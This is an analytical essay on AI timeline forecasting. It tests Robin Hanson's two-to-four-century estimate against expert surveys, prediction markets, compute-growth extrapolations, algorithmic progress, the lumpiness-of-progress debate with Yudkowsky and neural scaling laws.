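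Nine milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 survey had forecast, and none arrived later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of arriving so early. Some had already been reached before the survey. A poker program beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median forecast in 2022 for playing at that level was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and met five more milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

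"Nine early and none late" sounds worse than it is, because Alexander graded these forecasts within about a year. The earliest date on the 2022 list was 2024, so no milestone on it could be late yet. The 2016 list has the same problem to a lesser degree. All six of its early milestones were forecast for 2026, and none of those forecast for 2023 or before came early.

However, the grading date doesn't explain why eight events happened that the experts had considered very unlikely. If the experts had judged the probabilities well, about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive that early.

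Many of the median forecasts are a suspiciously round number of years away. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six exactly ten. Alexander suspects that forecasters choose a distance that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. He cites Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about thirty years ahead. If experts did only this, every milestone would have moved six years later between the two surveys, but the median milestone moved three years.

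By contrast, researchers put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. The wait shrank by 27 years, of which eight are due to the passage of time and 19 to researchers changing their forecasts.

Whether experts' forecasts were too late or too early seems to depend on the kind of task. The 2016 experts were too cautious about writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions, and too optimistic about laundry. Their most overcautious forecast may be the one for mathematics. In 2016 the median date for proving new theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. By July 2026, as Wiblin notes, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which looks like work of about that standard.

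Concrete forecasts don't look safer than abstract ones on this evidence. Dated milestones are about as concrete as questions about AI can be, yet the experts' forecasts for when language models would reach several of them were much too late. This doesn't show that the HLMI date is also too late. HLMI requires every task, so its date depends on the slowest ones, and those may be physical tasks like laundry, for which the 2016 forecasts were too early.

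### Other polls and forecasts

A small poll from October 2026 suggests how far opinion has moved. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes an online survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3 percent said that AGI exists already, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five. In total, two thirds thought AGI was no more than five years away. Yet 52.4 percent also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so a fair number must expect that breakthrough within five years. The poll is no substitute for the AI Impacts series, because it had few respondents and an undemanding definition of AGI.

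The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more careful panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, with members of the public for comparison. The experts disagree widely. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent or less.

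In the same year, *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. The experts gave 28 percent to a slow scenario in which AI is little more than a useful assistant. One commenter argues that the announcement misreports the panel's answers, so both percentages should be read with some caution.

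The panel's median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Portfolio reports that the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10 percent.

None of these answers gives a date for human-level AI, but Portfolio notes that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI labs do.

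Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make predictions and are scored on accuracy, were much earlier than those in the AI Impacts surveys when Alexander compared them. The site's two most popular AI questions are about when an AI will pass a set of tests. The easier set requires a system to pass the SAT college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder set covers expert knowledge across all subjects, programming at job-interview level, and building a Lego set. Both also require the system to explain its choices and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. In 2022, the forecasts for the two sets were the late 2020s or early 2030s.

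The forecast for the easier battery began at 2055, fell to 2033 after the language model GPT-3, rose again, and then dropped sharply in April 2022. Alexander couldn't find a good reason for the rise, and he thought the papers that set off the second drop only confirmed what most people already believed. Neither ChatGPT nor its successor GPT-4 moved the date much afterwards.

Neither battery of tests comes close to covering every human job. When Alexander wrote, Metaculus forecasters expected it to take one to five years to get from a system that passes them to one that beats people at everything. Adding five years to the later of the 2022 dates would still put that stronger system in the 2030s.

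## Whether past progress can be extended in a straight line

Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries assumes that each further percentage point of progress toward human-level AI will take as long as the earlier ones did. Anyone who expects human-level AI in the 2030s must think the remaining progress will be much faster than progress so far.

His poll gave him some reason to assume this, since five of the nine respondents who commented on the pace had seen no acceleration. The history of computing as a whole gives him another. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that hardware and algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs follow, both improved at a fairly steady rate over seventy years. Two years might bring a factor of three or only 1.5, instead of the doubling that the trend predicts,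 but he considers such fluctuations mild. He would project the same pace forward until something breaks it.

### Earlier booms

People have announced a break in the trend many times. Hanson counts peaks of excitement about automation about every thirty years, in the 1910s, 1930s, 1960s, 1980s and 2010s. He adds a scare in the 1820s, when many people thought machines would take all the jobs. In his interview with AI Impacts, he said that the main evidence in each boom was impressive demonstrations. In the 1960s, for example, people thought that a machine able to play chess could do anything. He grants that the Go program AlphaGo was a bigger jump than smooth progress would produce, but he thinks computing has seen similar jumps before.

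Hanson also argues in *This Time Isn't Different* that most earlier booms had cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data too, which are the usual reasons for thinking the latest boom is special.

This is a sensible warning against trusting demonstrations, but a weak forecast. Hanson says in the podcast that if people have made the same prediction five times, the chance that they are right this time may be no more than one in five. But someone who gives the present boom even a 20 percent chance of ending in human-level AI can't also be confident that it is centuries away. And if human-level AI ever arrives, it will probably follow a series of false alarms, so counting them can't show which boom will produce it.

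Hanson is more persuasive when he describes what a real break from past trends would look like. In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, he compares deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, to a new kind of pipe that is useful only for the very largest pipes. Such pipes make for vivid demonstrations, but most of the value of pipes is in the small ones. He had heard that most firms needed only simple statistics on clean data, and that most attempts to apply deep learning where prediction was valuable did worse than older methods. If the technology were about to remake the economy, he wrote, attempts to use it should show an "awe-inspiring rate of success" and bring in huge new revenue in many areas.

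Hanson backed this view by betting his colleague Alex Tabarrok that the GPT line of language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. He lost, according to Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020), a forecasting question about the wager. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that a single programming product, Anthropic's Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. As Hanson said when he described the bet, a billion dollars is tiny in the world economy, so his loss doesn't prove that a transformation is under way. But the newest systems did attract paying customers, which he had called the most direct sign to look for.

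### The savings account

A more basic objection concerns how to measure the distance to human-level AI. Mark Xu wrote it up from interviews with Carl Shulman, who has studied what evolution implies about the difficulty of AI. It starts with the example of a savings account.

Suppose someone has one dollar in an account that grows by 10 percent a year, and wants ten billion. The account reaches one billion after 217 years and ten billion 24 years later, after 241 years in all. A straight-line extrapolation made at one billion, a tenth of the target, would put the whole wait at 2,174 years, which is nine times the actual figure.

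A straight-line projection works if the saver measures progress on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts as an equal step. Getting from one dollar to ten billion takes ten such steps, so the saver is a tenth of the way there on reaching ten dollars. That takes 24 years, so the projected total is 240 years, which is about right.

During the twenty years that the researchers in Hanson's poll were judging, the computing power available for AI grew roughly a thousandfold. If a field covered 5 percent of the distance to human-level ability in that time, projecting another 5 percent for the next twenty years on the grounds that things will go on as before assumes another thousandfold increase in computing. Extending that projection for centuries assumes the same increase every twenty years.

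Xu works this out for the 372 years that AI Impacts calculated from Hanson's poll. He counts only two sources of growth:

- The price of computation has fallen tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 372 years it would fall by a factor of about 10⁴⁸.
- The world economy has grown by about 3.5 percent a year. If it continued to, developers could spend about 10⁵ times as much on a single model.

Together these give 10⁵³ times as much computation. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, so the largest training run in the 2390s would use 10⁷⁶ FLOP. Xu regards this as conservative because it ignores the rising share of the economy spent on AI computing.

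The training run would need about 10⁷⁶ FLOP, or 10³⁵ times as much computation as evolution, the only process known to have produced human intelligence. The researcher Ajeya Cotra put evolution's computation at about 10⁴¹ FLOP in a forecast that *Biological Anchors* explains. The run would also be physically impossible with ordinary computers, which must use a minimum amount of energy for every bit they erase. By a rough calculation, all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could power only about 10⁵⁵ erasures.

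Xu concludes that human-level AI can't require anything like this, and that researchers will therefore report faster progress as computing grows, with the last few tenfold increases counting the most. He gives the example of chimpanzees, which appeared after more than 99 percent of evolution's timespan and more than 90 percent of the growth in brain size. People would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90 percent of the way to human level.

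The objection is weaker against the larger survey. The answers of its eight veterans imply 142 years, for which the same calculation gives about 10⁴³ FLOP. Xu calls this more arguable but still extremely high, since engineers can design things on purpose and natural selection can't. But estimates of how much computation evolution used are very uncertain. An earlier one by Shulman and Bostrom ranged from 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹, so 10⁴³ can't be ruled out.

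The 36 years implied by the whole sample correspond to only about 10²⁸ FLOP at the same slow growth rate. Xu objects to the 36-year figure for a different reason, arguing that many of those respondents were describing years when the computing used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold annually, a rate nobody could sustain for three decades.

### What Hanson could reply

One possible reply is that computing power was never the bottleneck. If people wouldn't know how to build a mind even with unlimited computers, progress depends on new ideas, and cheap chips don't necessarily help people find them sooner. Human-level AI might then come in 2392 without needing 10⁷⁶ FLOP.

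Hanson can't easily use this reply, because he thinks people find better algorithms largely because hardware gets cheaper. He says in the podcast that particular algorithms have become more efficient at about the same rate as hardware. This surprised him, since the software gains didn't require a huge industry like the one that makes chips. He finds it plausible that the rates match because many methods need a large fixed amount of computation, so nobody can try them until computers are cheap enough.

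But he could also reply that he already uses a logarithmic scale. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he considers how good machines must become to displace people from each job, and supposes that these thresholds are spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude. Exponential improvement would then displace workers at a slow, steady rate. If machines took over another 2 percent of jobs with each tenfold improvement, they would take over only 6 percent with a thousandfold improvement.

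Elsewhere Hanson measures the remaining progress in doublings of the world economy. The economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries, the middle of his range, contain twenty doublings. If brain emulations arrived halfway through, programmed AI would still be ten doublings away. He expects emulations to make the economy double every month or faster, so those ten doublings would take ten months or less. "Two to four centuries" is therefore how long about twenty doublings would take at today's rate of growth.

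Hanson, Xu and Shulman all connect progress to inputs that grow exponentially, so their disagreement is about how many tenfold steps remain before human level. Hanson thinks there are a great many, while Xu and Shulman think evolution shows that there can't be so many. Xu and Shulman seem to have the better argument, at least against the 5 percent answers. Cotra's estimate for evolution could be far too low, for instance because it leaves out the physical world in which the animals had to survive. But it would have to be too low by a factor of 10³⁵ for the extrapolation to hold.

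The chimpanzee example is less convincing. Hanson told AI Impacts that a human without accumulated culture isn't much better than a chimpanzee. He thinks a few modest improvements let humans learn from one another, and the large gap in ability built up afterwards. If so, the last stretch of brain growth didn't produce most of the difference by itself. But a language model is trained on what earlier generations wrote down, so it may not have to repeat that process.

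### Years, doublings or computing

The choice of unit makes a large difference after 2012, because the computing that goes into AI has grown much faster than the economy.

Suppose a field covers 5 to 10 percent of the distance with each thousandfold rise in computing. The whole distance is then 30 to 60 tenfold steps. AlexNet, the image classifier that helped set off the deep learning boom, was one of the largest training runs of 2012 and took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual estimate. The largest known run listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, is for Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a billionfold increase in thirteen years, or nine tenfold steps.

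The future rate of growth is a guess, so the table uses three rates. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has grown fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The slowest rate, 1.54-fold, combines Epoch's figure of 49 percent annual improvement in chip performance per dollar with Xu's 3.5 percent for economic growth.

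| | 10% per thousandfold | 5% per thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Covered from 1992 to 2012 | 10% | 5% |
| Covered from 2012 to 2025 | 30% | 15% |
| Still to go | 60%, or 18 tenfold steps | 80%, or 48 tenfold steps |
| Human level at 5× a year | 2051 | 2094 |
| Human level at 2.5× a year | 2070 | 2146 |
| Human level at 1.54× a year | 2121 | 2280 |
| Size of the final training run | 5 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10⁷⁴ FLOP |

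The same two answers gave 2192 and 2392 when counted in calendar years. Even the slowest growth rate makes those dates 71 and 112 years earlier. In each case, about 47 of those years come from growth that has already happened. The rest come from the assumed future rate of 1.54-fold a year, which is somewhat faster than a thousandfold every twenty years (1.41-fold a year).

The example assumes that every tenfold step brings the same amount of progress. Xu denies this, and if the last steps bring more, the example's dates are too late. The example also assumes that computing can stand in for all the other inputs, and that the typical subfield benefits from the largest training runs. That seems doubtful for robotic grasping, where nobody had a billion times as much useful data in 2025 as in 2012.

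Xu's thousandfold growth counts only the computing that a constant share of the economy could buy, while the billionfold growth since 2012 also reflects much larger budgets. If the biggest AI programs grew more than a thousandfold between 1992 and 2012, each 5 or 10 percent of progress took more computing than the table allows, and the dates should be later.

Errors in the estimates for particular models matter less. Developers seldom publish their figures, and Epoch AI could only estimate the training compute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. But a tenfold error changes the share covered by at most about 3 percentage points and, at the fastest growth rate, moves the date by a year and a half.

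A bigger problem is that the largest run doesn't always produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 wasn't rated much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably still used more computing in total, once experiments are included, and that final runs will probably start growing again. The table leaves out experiments, so it may understate recent progress.

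### How long computing can keep growing

The fastest rate in the table can't last until 2051. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has grown fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If that growth continued, Anthropic's spending would exceed the output of the world economy in about six years.

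Some sources of growth may run out sooner. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that an end to this trend could slow that growth after 2027. The leading developers can also increase their compute by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that they probably used less than half of them at the end of 2025, so they have some room left, but eventually their growth will depend on how fast the total number of chips grows.

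A slowdown doesn't necessarily restore Hanson's timeline. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a slowdown using OpenAI's past spending and its projections to 2030. In that scenario, which the paper describes as primarily illustrative, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is longer for harder tasks and higher reliability. A four-year delay is still small compared with the differences in the table.

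Forecasts based on computing can also be too late. Cotra's 2020 forecast estimated how much computing human-level AI would need and when developers could afford it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, judges the forecast's premises "impressively correct" and its conclusion twenty years too late. Nobody can confirm the size of that error until human-level AI exists. But the forecast got the growth in computing about right, and its date already looks too late to people who have followed the field since.

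*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that people who distrust hunches and want empirical trends may have had good reason to expect slow progress five or ten years ago, when there was little to measure, but that this caution no longer clearly favours long timelines. Hanson, who appeals to the outside view, reasonably prefers past rates to impressive demonstrations, but there are now several past rates to choose from, and he hasn't shown that progress per calendar year is the right one.

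### Better algorithms, and AI that works on AI

Developers also get better results from the same amount of computing. Tamay Besiroglu, who studies the economics of computing, estimated that better algorithms and training techniques double the "effective compute" of language models about every eight months. Effective compute is the amount of computing that older methods would have needed for the same result. His estimate had large error bars, and he thought growth in actual computing accounted for perhaps two thirds of progress. His doubling time amounts to a 2.8-fold increase a year, while some newer estimates are between fourfold and sixfold.

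Adding these gains to the example brings the dates forward only if algorithmic progress has sped up as much as the growth in computing has, because the researchers in Hanson's poll had seen algorithms improve too. If Hanson is right that algorithms improved about as fast as hardware, each 5 or 10 percent took a thousandfold rise in computing and another thousandfold rise in efficiency. Extending Besiroglu's rate back to 2012 gives an efficiency gain of slightly less than a millionfold by 2025, though this is a stretch because he estimated the rate for language models. The field would then have covered 12 to 25 percent of the way since 2012, compared with 15 to 30 percent in the table. At the fastest rate for computing, human level would arrive in 2059 or 2111, a little later than before.

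Progress may have sped up recently. Epoch combines many tests into one capabilities index, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. For non-reasoning models, the rate is 6 points a year. Index points aren't shares of the distance to human level, but a straight line leaves out changes of pace like this.

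AI might also speed up progress by doing some of the research itself, though the effect so far seems modest. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work at a leading developer 1.6 times as fast, but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour and researchers also need computers for their experiments. If progress stayed 1.2 times as fast, the 180 to 380 years left in Hanson's calculation would fall to between 150 and 317.

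The forecasters who expect much shorter timelines think that AI will contribute more to AI research over time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that progress in 2026 will be a decent amount faster than in 2025, whereas its author had earlier expected it to be a bit slower. The forecast changed partly because AI has become more useful for AI research.

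The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, was doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously thought.

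These dates depend a good deal on judgement. Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he thinks is needed from three years to one, because a new AI model impressed him. A few months earlier, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had reported that improvements to the forecasting model changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence did.

Hanson doubts that extra research effort speeds up innovation in proportion. He made the point about emulated researchers, but it applies to AI as well. He argues that most useful innovation happens outside formal research, and that in some measured cases progress grows with roughly the square root of the number of researchers. Even then, if AI did the work of a hundred times as many researchers, the pace would rise tenfold, and 180 to 380 years would become 18 to 38. The gain would be smaller if the supply of computers for experiments didn't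 grow along with the number of researchers.

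## Why programming a mind might be slow work

More researchers, human or artificial, would help less if a mind consists of a great many separate abilities and somebody has to work out each one. Hanson thinks minds are like that, and his estimate of two to four centuries does not allow for a shortcut.

### How much there is to write

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing estimated the work of programming a machine to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that the program would need about a billion binary digits, half of what he gave for an edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself, so he thought about sixty people could finish in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. (They would also have to work nearly every day of the year.)

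Turing wanted a quicker method, so he suggested programming a child's mind instead and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and that people would only have to program the mechanism.

His sixty people would put in 3,000 person-years, which a company with 6,000 programmers could do today in six months. If programming a mind takes centuries, the slow part has to be finding out what to write.

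The longest attempt to write down common sense by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. His team used formal logic to record facts that everybody knows and encyclopaedias leave out. For example, Cyc could work out that trees die from the facts that every tree is a plant and that plants eventually die. Lenat hoped that Cyc would one day have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading on its own.

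In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. According to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, *Cyc* (2025), after forty years it had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and contained about 30 million assertions. So the team worked about six times as long as planned and wrote 120 times as much. Each person therefore worked about twenty times faster than Lenat had expected, though many assertions are simple facts, which take less time to write than rules. He badly underestimated the size of the job. Cyc found some paying customers, but it never began learning on its own as he had hoped.

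This history could support Hanson, since 30 million pieces of common sense were not enough. It could also mean that writing it all down is the wrong method, as Turing concluded before anyone had tried. Hanson defended Cyc in 2008. He liked the lesson Lenat had drawn from his own earlier programs, that architecture (the overall design of a system) is overrated and AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

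### Many small tools

Hanson also got one of his main ideas about knowledge from Lenat, and he explains it to the podcaster Richard Hanania in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. Knowledge forms a hierarchy from abstract to specific. The manager of a coal plant knows some thermodynamics, which applies to any engine, but also knows where the pipes enter the building and what schedules the employees keep. Lenat observed that the vast majority of useful knowledge is specific. A general insight is worth more than a specific one because it applies in more places, but Hanson thinks most of the value still lies fairly far down the hierarchy.

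Hanania wasn't sure, and said that if he had to choose, he would rather know the germ theory of disease than have a surgeon's detailed knowledge of techniques. Hanson replied that schools make abstractions look more valuable than they are, and that graduates find out in their first job how little they can do. Abstractions also often come late. People built steam engines before they worked out the thermodynamics that explained them, although the theory then made it easier to invent better engines.

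In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson says that most of the value in what people learn at work, and in the advantages that firms and nations have, also comes from lots of little things. He sees no reason why intelligence should be an exception. He suspects that people think it is one because they picture a brilliant academic, such as the mathematician John von Neumann, and assume that his mind must have been better in about five ways rather than 100,000.

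If minds do consist of many tools, improving one has little effect on the whole. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) gives this as the main reason Hanson doubts that a few more innovations would produce human-level AI. He thinks the brain has many modules with different structures, and that a single mental task may use many of them. If a task depended equally on a hundred modules, for instance, perfecting one would close only a hundredth of the gap. He compares this to Google, whose advances in software gave it a big lead in its own industry but no particular advantage in most others.

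*The Age of Em* lists fifteen reasons of this kind in one paragraph, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Two come from the history of AI. Hanson writes that in sixty years of research, high-level architecture has made only a modest difference to how well systems perform, and that proposals for new architectures are increasingly rare. Others concern people, who are bad at most mental tasks that their ancestors had no use for. We would expect this if the brain were a collection of special tools, and it is harder to explain if the brain runs on one general method.

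The paragraph is worded more confidently than its sources justify. One reader commented that the cited sources make a much weaker case, and Muehlhauser agreed. Bayesian Investor notes that the two claims about AI history have no citations. He thinks most of the reasons are probably true but finds it hard to judge their relevance, and he gives Hanson maybe a 15 percent chance of being basically right about the timing of programmed AI.

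Hanson makes another argument, about how code ages, in a 2019 post reprinted in *Our Future*, a collection of his writing. Programmers who need something new usually write a separate piece of software and don't spend long organising it. As they adapt it to changing conditions, it becomes fragile, or "rots", until it's easier to start again. Evolution couldn't keep adding separate pieces in this way, because a brain has little room and uses a lot of energy. It had to keep finding better abstractions so that the same tissue could do more. Hanson concludes that the brain's code is tangled but extremely well integrated, and that for a long time ordinary software could match it on the brain's best tasks only with unrealistically large investments.

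### How lumpiness affects the date

If most of the value is in small tools, most innovations should be small too, and progress shouldn't be lumpy. Hanson's favourite illustration is the best locomotive in each year. Speed and energy efficiency rise fairly steadily, with an occasional jump, and the biggest jumps account for a small part of the total improvement. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) he calls both very lumpy advances and technologies that broadly improve abilities "quite rare".

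*How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, proposes a way to test whether progress in machine learning is much lumpier than in other fields. It assumes that bigger advances should get more citations. An article in *Science* reports that citations follow the same curve in most disciplines, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. If machine learning is much lumpier than other fields, its papers should depart from that curve. Hanson expected that they wouldn't, but he didn't do the calculation.

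I'm not sure the test would settle much. Hanson's measure divides a paper's citations by the average for its field, and machine learning papers get many more citations on average. So the paper on image-recognition networks that *Nature* ranked in 2025 as the most cited of the century may not show that the field is unusually lumpy. Hanson raised a more serious problem in a note added to the post. The citations of an advance might depend only on its rank within its field, and ranks have the same distribution in every field. He thought this unlikely, but if it's true, the curve would look the same however lumpy the field was.

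Lumpiness matters for forecasts because it determines how far the actual date could be from the expected one. Suppose human-level AI takes two centuries on average. If it depends on a single discovery that is equally likely in any year, the chance of it arriving next year is 1 in 200, which Hanson grants would be high enough to worry about. If it depends on many small advances, he says, it will take perhaps 10 percent more or less than two centuries and almost certainly won't happen soon.

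A simple model fills in the cases between. Say that the work consists of a number of discoveries, one after another, each taking the same time on average and each equally likely to come at any moment:

| Discoveries needed | Average time for each | Chance of finishing within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 22% |
| 2 | 100 years | 9% |
| 5 | 40 years | 1% |
| 100 | 2 years | Practically none |

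With a hundred discoveries, the standard deviation is 20 years, which matches Hanson's 10 percent. Even five discoveries make an early surprise unlikely. But the model assumes an average of 200 years in all four rows, so smooth progress makes the date more predictable but no later.

The biggest gap in the argument, it seems to me, is that a thousand small innovations can arrive quickly if enough people are looking for them. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote a book on AI, makes a similar point in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He agrees with Hanson that no single system will suddenly race ahead, but calls the idea that AI is unlikely in the coming century "very shaky". He compares AI to aviation, in which hardly anyone invested before 1910. Once people saw that aeroplanes worked, money and talent poured in, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international routes. Hall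 thought in 2016 that something similar was beginning in AI.

To get from "many small innovations" to "centuries", Hanson needs to know how many innovations are left and how fast people find them. In a 2008 post in *Our Future*, he says that AI's "old-timers" have a rough sense of both. His example is Roger Schank, an AI pioneer who used to tell reporters that machines would be as smart as people within his lifetime. Schank later decided that it wouldn't happen in his grandson's lifetime either, and that AI would instead produce specialized systems, such as one covering every shipping accident and its cause. Hanson had come to much the same view after nine years in the field. But his poll asked for the same rough sense of distance and speed, so the argument about tools isn't independent evidence for the two to four centuries, though it is a reason to expect that no sudden discovery will shorten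 them.

### The debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson argued about this at length in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who then shared a blog with him. The book that collects their exchange also includes a live debate from 2011. They argued about "foom", a scenario in which one AI improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world within days or months. Hanson could be right about foom and wrong about timelines, since many teams could reach human-level AI early and at about the same time. But both questions depend on whether a few deep insights could produce most of the progress in AI, as Yudkowsky thought.

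Yudkowsky later offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence. This 2017 DeepMind program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky stressed that the program had improved by discarding everything people had learned about Go. He thought this was very different from Hanson's view that an AI has to duplicate the work of human civilisation bit by bit.

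Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also told AI Impacts about a blog post which found that the Go programs' improvement was ahead of the trend when measured by years, but on trend when measured by the computing power devoted to the problem.

That is a good defence against the charge that progress is lumpy, and it would also work for language models. But Hanson avoids the lumpiness by measuring progress against computing, the unit least favourable to his timeline.

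### Why people left chimpanzees behind

General intelligence has appeared only once, in human evolution, and both sides cite this as evidence. A human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's and about three times as many neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel describes it as an ordinary primate brain on a larger scale, yet only humans build technology such as power stations.

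Yudkowsky's side argues that the several million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated were too short for natural selection to produce thousands of complicated new mental tools. A few changes, perhaps with more of the same brain tissue, must have been enough to produce a mind that can do physics. If so, a few changes may do the same for a machine.

Hanson accepts the anatomy and attributes the gap to accumulated culture. He told AI Impacts that to copy a skill, a person has to watch closely, map the movements onto their own body and control their hands well enough to repeat them. Language also helped, and a slightly different mouth makes more distinct sounds. Chimpanzees can nearly do each of these things, but only people passed the threshold at which culture builds up. He draws on the literature on cultural evolution, including Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*.

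I find Hanson's account plausible, but it supports his timeline less than he thinks. Gradual change can have sudden results when it crosses a threshold. One reader of Overcoming Bias compared this to the first nuclear bomb, where many small improvements each added nothing to the yield until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. If AI has to pass a similar threshold in its ability to learn from what people already know, we can't infer much about the pace afterwards from slow progress before it. Hanson told Open Philanthropy that a large enough community of AIs might advance faster through something like cultural evolution, and added that computers have long been able to share knowledge easily.

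The age of the brain's other tools does support his claim. He thinks most of what a human brain does is far older than humanity, so AI would have to match the mouse before the last small step to a human mind could matter. He said in 2019 that computers had passed the computing power of a mouse's brain a while ago, and that of a cockroach long before, but that no machine could do everything either animal does.

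### One recipe for many abilities

The most direct challenge to Hanson's argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Sutton accepts that minds are complicated. He argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while, but that general methods based on search and learning overtake those programs as computing gets cheaper. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human ideas of good play. General methods later won in Go, speech recognition and computer vision too, mostly through learning.

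Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", as Hanson might. But Sutton concludes that people should stop trying to put those contents in and should build methods that can find them. Open Philanthropy had made the same objection to Hanson in 2016, arguing that an extremely capable AI might be very complicated but that a small set of learning algorithms could have produced the complexity. The idea is the same as in Turing's notebook, but the estimate of how much mechanism is needed is different.

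How long a mind takes to program depends more on whether people have to make each of its tools themselves than on how many tools it has. Evidence from language models suggests that people don't have to, which counts against Hanson's view.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how well models of many sizes predict the next piece of text. The error, or "loss", fell smoothly as they used more data, larger models and more computing. For computing, the relationship was roughly

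loss ∝ (computing)^−0.05

so ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Fitted curves like this are called scaling laws. They would be a curiosity if the models had only got better at guessing words. But when OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes that year, the larger ones were also generally better at translation, arithmetic and answering questions. Nobody had written a separate program for each task.

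*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Eric Michaud and colleagues, proposes an explanation close to Hanson's toolbox. Suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge and skill, a few of them useful all the time and most of them rarely. If the usefulness of the *k*-th most useful piece is proportional to *k*^−(1+*a*), a network that has learned the first *n* pieces has a remaining error proportional to *n*^−*a*. The smooth curve then comes from learning thousands of small things in order of usefulness. Nobody has shown that large models work this way in general. If they do, Hanson correctly described what a mind contains, but a network can still learn those contents through a single training method.

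The same formula gives his estimate some support. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing. The rare tools are learned last and take the most computing. Loss isn't the same as ability, and a small reduction in loss may matter a lot, but a curve this flat suggests that the method won't learn everything soon.

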